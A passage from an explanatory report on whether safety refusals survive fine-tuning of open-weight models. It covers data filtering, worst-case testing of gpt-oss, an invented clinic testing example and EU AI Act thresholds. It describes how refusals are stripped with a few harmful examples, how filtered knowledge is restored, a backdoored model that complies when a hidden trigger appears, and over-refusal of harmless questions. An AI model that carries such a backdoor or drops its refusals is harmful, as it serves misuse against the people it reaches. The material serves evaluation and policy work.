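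The problem affects more than one method. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper, O'Brien and others, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. It found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but that the best figure confirmed by anyone other than the developers was several hundred.

In many cases, developers claim that a model resists at least ten times as many fine-tuning steps as it withstands in outside tests, although step counts only roughly measure the amount of fine-tuning. Someone choosing a model should give much more weight to an outside team's test than to the developers' own, and should treat a claim of thousands of steps that no outside team has tested as a claim of perhaps a few hundred.

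Open-weight models also face threats other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that a safeguard tested only against fine-tuning may fail when users manipulate prompts or activations, which can require far fewer resources.

### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

If refusals can't be made durable, a developer can try to ensure that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal once they are gone. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications). They used a list of terms to flag documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining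 set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as one trained on unfiltered data on tests of unrelated abilities.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. A model can get 46% of these right without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

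The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

This is the strongest result for any built-in safeguard covered here, but it has the limits of a test by the safeguard's own developers. They trained for a long time but tried few variations, with four runs whose average they reported, whereas TamperBench reports the worst of 40. The dose was also small compared with pretraining:

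550 billion / 305 million ≈ 1,800

so the models resisted a dose equal to about one part in 1,800 of their original training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. However, the $50 covers training only to the end of the test, when the filtered models still resisted fine-tuning, so a full reversal might cost more. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker who can afford to train ten times as long.

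O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expect suitable data to be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their paper is more cautious than the University of Oxford (2025) press release, in which Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports that claim for the attempts they made, up to a certain length.

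Filtering also has to be thorough. Anthropic researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, which seems to mean that the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology-related datasets for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports no visible effect in a comparison with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability.

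O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not from learning a general willingness to comply. A model needs no rare facts to write a threatening message or a fraudulent email, so no practical filter would remove that ability.

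A filtered model can also use information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this, and combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either method did alone. No combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

### The same test on protein models

Developers of biological models have relied on filtering pretraining data more than most other developers have. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, have no refusals for fine-tuning to remove, and usually have open weights. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing these models.

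Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, tested this by pretraining models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They could compare the two versions to tell what the filter had removed, which is impossible for most released models.

The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter's effect on viral predictions therefore grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

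Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance. The table shows how much computation, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), was needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting missing parts of viral sequences.

| Model size | Computation for full recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

The largest figure corresponds to $79 or less. Recovery cost three to six times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, but the larger model also needs about four times as much computation per token, so the number of tokens needed may have been about the same. If cost grew in proportion to model size, a model 100 times as large would cost about $8,000 to restore, which is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. This estimate is a long extrapolation from models trained only once at each size.

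These results don't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies differ in how hard the missing data is to collect, which O'Brien and colleagues considered decisive. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding it from their estimate. Filtering may still be a considerable obstacle when the knowledge is hard to collect. But recovering a lost ability may not always require the missing data. The AI company Scale and its academic partners report that harmful knowledge can persist inside filtered biological models. In the protein experiments, even fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral data restored part of the lost ability.

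### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the refusals, and measure the model's abilities without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The usual safety tests examine only the released version, which can be misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but scored above the human expert baseline after further training.

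OpenAI imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and largely preserved the model's abilities. It then went further than most studies of refusals by training separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

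The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to search the web more effectively. The cybersecurity version hardly improved, because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor use of time and tools. Measuring only the refusal rate would not have shown that refusals had been suppressing a real capability in biology but not in cybersecurity.

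OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, worse on the other three, and no better in cybersecurity. It was at most slightly ahead of the best open models in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

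The test was demanding but could still have underestimated the worst case, because OpenAI had limited training data, used fairly simple tools and did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. OpenAI also did not give the other open models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

Few other developers seem to have been doing anything similar at the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing them with the safeguards removed.

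A worst-case test needs to be repeated for every release, because it compares one model with the alternatives available at the time. OpenAI's paper also warns against relying only on such comparisons. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the combined increase in danger reaches a level that nobody would have approved in one step.

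## From test results to a claim about the fine-tuned model

Nobody can check a claim that a fine-tuned model "is still safe", because it names no test and no size of loss. A useful claim gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and find out whether the claim is wrong. It has six parts:

- The exact model. The claim names the starting model and its version, and identifies the tuned weights, for example by a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does).
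- The fine-tuning data, including what kind it was, how many examples there were and who supplied them.
- The training method, with the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and any repair afterwards.
- The test requests and the judge, with the system prompt and temperature.
- The result as a count with its interval (a bare 2% could mean one request in 50 or six in 300), beside the starting model's result on the same requests.
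- Over-refusal, again for both models.

### When to test again

A developer's published refusal rate applies to the weights the developer tested. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and the published rate is a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's refusal rate. In Seth and colleagues' experiments, for example, Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its refusals after training on mathematics but few after training on code.

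*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how aviation and medicine handle changes to an approved product. To modify a certified aircraft, a company needs a further certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. In the EU and UK, a drug company can make a minor change to a licensed medicine and notify the regulator, but needs approval before a major one.

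The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on refusals, since ten harmful examples can do more damage than thousands of harmless ones. It is safer to repeat the whole test after any change to the weights, and part of it after a change in how people use the model.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Any further training, including a repair or another round on the same task | Everything |
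| A new version of the starting model, tuned on the same data | Everything, on both models |
| Compressing the weights or merging them with another model's | Everything |
| A new system prompt, chat format or temperature | Harmful and harmless requests |
| New users, topics or languages | Requests written for them |
| A new judge or test set | Both models, because the old and new rates aren't comparable |

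Williams and colleagues suggest that some modifiers should only have to show that the changed model stays within the original developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). The developer could leave a margin in that argument for likely modifications. For refusals, it is hard to see how anyone would set the margin, because the loss depends so much on the combination of model and data, so the modifier would have to run the test anyway.

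### A worked example

The clinic in this example and all its figures are invented.

A clinic downloads an aligned model with 8 billion parameters to turn doctors' notes into plain letters and answer patients' questions about them. It trains the model with LoRA on 5,000 harmless records for three epochs, in batches of 16, or about 313 steps per epoch.

Before training, the clinic writes down its rules:

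- At least 80% of 500 test letters must be accurate.
- The 95% interval for harmful compliance must lie wholly below 5%, both on 300 general requests and on 300 medical ones. With 300 requests, that allows at most seven failures.
- On 250 harmless medical questions that sound alarming, the refusal rate may be at most five points above the starting model's.
- If two repairs fail, the clinic rejects the model.

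It also sets aside a second set of requests, of the same kinds and sizes, and doesn't touch it during development.

| Version | Accurate letters | General harmful requests answered (of 300) | Medical harmful requests answered (of 300) | Harmless questions refused (of 250) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62% | 3 | 5 | 20 | Baseline |
| Epoch 1 | 74% | 24 | 39 | 12 | Keep training |
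| Epoch 2 | 81% | 15 | 33 | 11 | Keep training |
| Epoch 3 | 83% | 6 | 30 | 10 | Repair |
| First repair | 83% | 0 | 1 | 61 | Discard |
| Second repair | 82% | 2 | 6 | 22 | Run the second test |

After the first epoch, the model fails on accuracy and on both sets of harmful requests. After the second, its letters are good enough but it still answers too many harmful requests. The clinic continues to the third epoch as planned, partly because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness often rose early in training and then fell.

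At the third epoch, the model passes the general test, answering 6 of the 300 requests (2.0%, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%). A clinic that had used only a general test would have accepted it. But the model also answers 30 of the 300 medical requests (10.0%, with an interval of 7.1% to 13.9%), so the clinic can't accept it and tries a repair.

For the first repair, the clinic trains the model briefly on 20 refusals of harmful medical requests. The model then refuses nearly all harmful requests, but also a quarter of the harmless questions. The clinic discards this version and goes back to the weights from the third epoch. The second repair uses the same 20 refusals plus 20 harmless questions with helpful answers, and the resulting model satisfies every rule.

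The clinic doesn't accept it yet. It has compared five tuned versions on the same requests and chosen one by its scores, so some of the winner's success may be luck. On the second set of requests, the repaired model answers 3 general and 7 medical harmful requests and refuses 23 harmless questions. Seven is the most that the rules allow. With an eighth, the clinic would have had to reject the model, since it had used up both repairs. It accepts the model and writes:

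> We tuned [model and version] with LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 harmless patient records from our own clinic, then repaired it with 20 refusals and 20 answered harmless questions. The other settings and the checksum of the weights are in the training log. On requests we had not used before, the tuned model answered 3 of 300 general harmful requests (1.0%, 95% interval 0.3% to 2.9%) and 7 of 300 medical ones (2.3%, 1.1% to 4.7%). The starting model answered 2 of the general requests and 6 of the medical ones. The tuned model refused 23 of 250 harmless medical questions (9.2%, 6.2% to 13.4%), and the starting model refused 21. All requests were single, plainly worded questions in English, with our own system prompt and temperature 0. [Named judge] scored the replies, and two doctors checked 100 of its verdicts. This claim applies only to these weights and this system prompt.

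Another assessor could repeat this test and disagree with the result. They could also disagree with the 5% limit, which is based on a judgement about what the clinic's patients might ask and how much harm a bad answer could do. A service open to the general public might need a stricter limit.

### What a passing test cannot show

The clinic's claim covers only requests like the ones it tested, not disguised requests or long conversations. It also gives no reason to think the refusals would survive more fine-tuning.

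Testing with plain requests also can't rule out behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose. Qi and colleagues, for example, trained a model to respond to a hidden trigger. It complied with 4.2% of 330 plain requests (95% interval 2.5% to 7.0%), but with 63.3% when the trigger was present. Testing thousands more plain requests would narrow the interval but wouldn't reveal the higher rate.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a sharp condition by accident, so the risk depends mostly on who could have planted one. The clinic chose its own data and downloaded the weights from the original developer, so a plain test is reasonably informative. An assessor who receives a tuned model from a stranger has much less reason to trust the same score. The claim should therefore include who supplied the weights and the data.

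### Who is responsible for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes the provider.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the kind of large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold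 is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

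EU lawmakers also revised the Act in 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says that the revision delays some requirements and simplifies duties for smaller organisations. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third criterion. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

The clinic is far below the threshold, so the original developer remains the provider of the model. The clinic is still subject to other laws, including those on liability, because the guidelines cover only the AI Act. How the clinic uses the model may also matter more than the fine-tuning. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out that an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by using a general-purpose model for something like medical diagnosis. Drafting letters probably wouldn't make the clinic such a provider, but suggesting diagnoses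 in them might.

If the clinic uses a hosted fine-tuning service, it is less clear whether the clinic or the company running the service counts as the modifier. The European Commission would decide case by case, but it treats control of the weights as an important factor, which points towards the company.

Developers can use contracts to shift some of the burden to customers. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests writing commercial licences that restrict what kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do and make the customer cover any fines its breaches cause. Restricting fine-tuning is harder with open models. To keep its exemption from some documentation duties, a developer must let anyone modify the model freely, although the licence can include proportionate safety terms on the model's use. A developer might therefore lose its exemption if its licence required safety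 data in every fine-tuning run, as Qi and colleagues proposed.

### The threshold and the doses that remove refusals

The Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for the computation used in training:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters about the same, so a third of the original training computation is roughly a third of the tokens. If the developer of the clinic's model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. At 500 tokens per record, the clinic's three epochs use 7.5 million tokens. Five epochs on ten harmful examples, which broke the refusals of two models in 2023, would use 25,000 tokens if the examples were the same length as the records.

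clinic: 5 trillion / 7.5 million ≈ 670,000 times below the threshold

ten harmful examples: 5 trillion / 25,000 = 200 million times below it

The clinic would need more than 3 billion records to cross the threshold in three epochs. Even O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attempt to restore filtered knowledge was about 600 times too small to cross it for the model they used.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the clinic's harmless run used 300 times as much computation as the harmful one. Any threshold low enough to catch fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would also catch almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

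There is still a good case for a threshold of this kind. Williams and colleagues note that computation is relatively easy to measure and that a threshold based on it tends to cover the modifiers with the most resources. A modifier can also calculate it before training, without disputes over judges or test sets. They report that the website Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A rule that covered all of those would burden small organisations most, and regulators could hardly enforce it.

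For most models, a provider's duties are documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and a modifier has to cover only the modification. If the clinic counted as a provider, it would have to describe its 5,000 records, but it wouldn't have to find out whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The threshold therefore harms safety less than one might infer from the figure of 200 million.

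This defence is weaker for models with systemic risk, whose providers must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Commission shifts those duties to anyone who makes a large change to a model because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change's effects. By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee the effects of small changes, including the easy removal of refusals. OpenAI did so when, before releasing gpt-oss, it tested a version with the refusals removed.

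The main objection, which Williams and colleagues also raise, is that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards while staying far below the threshold. They add that any particular figure is somewhat arbitrary and that modifiers can stop just below it. The threshold may also miss large gains in capability. They cite a study of ways to improve a finished model with little extra computation. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. When a method involved fine-tuning, that step typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

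The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who strips the refusals from one of the most advanced models has significantly changed that model's systemic risk. The *General FAQ* would make that argument harder, since it treats the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

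*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers measuring the change directly by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. It also considers proxies such as computation. Comparing individual answers would detect lost refusals if the questions included harmful requests. But these comparisons can only be made after the fine-tuning, so a modifier couldn't tell in advance which duties would apply.

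The two approaches could serve different purposes. The amount of computation is a reasonable basis for deciding who must document a model, while a short refusal test would suit anyone who offers a tuned model to the public, whatever the size of the change. The clinic's test took 850 requests per version.
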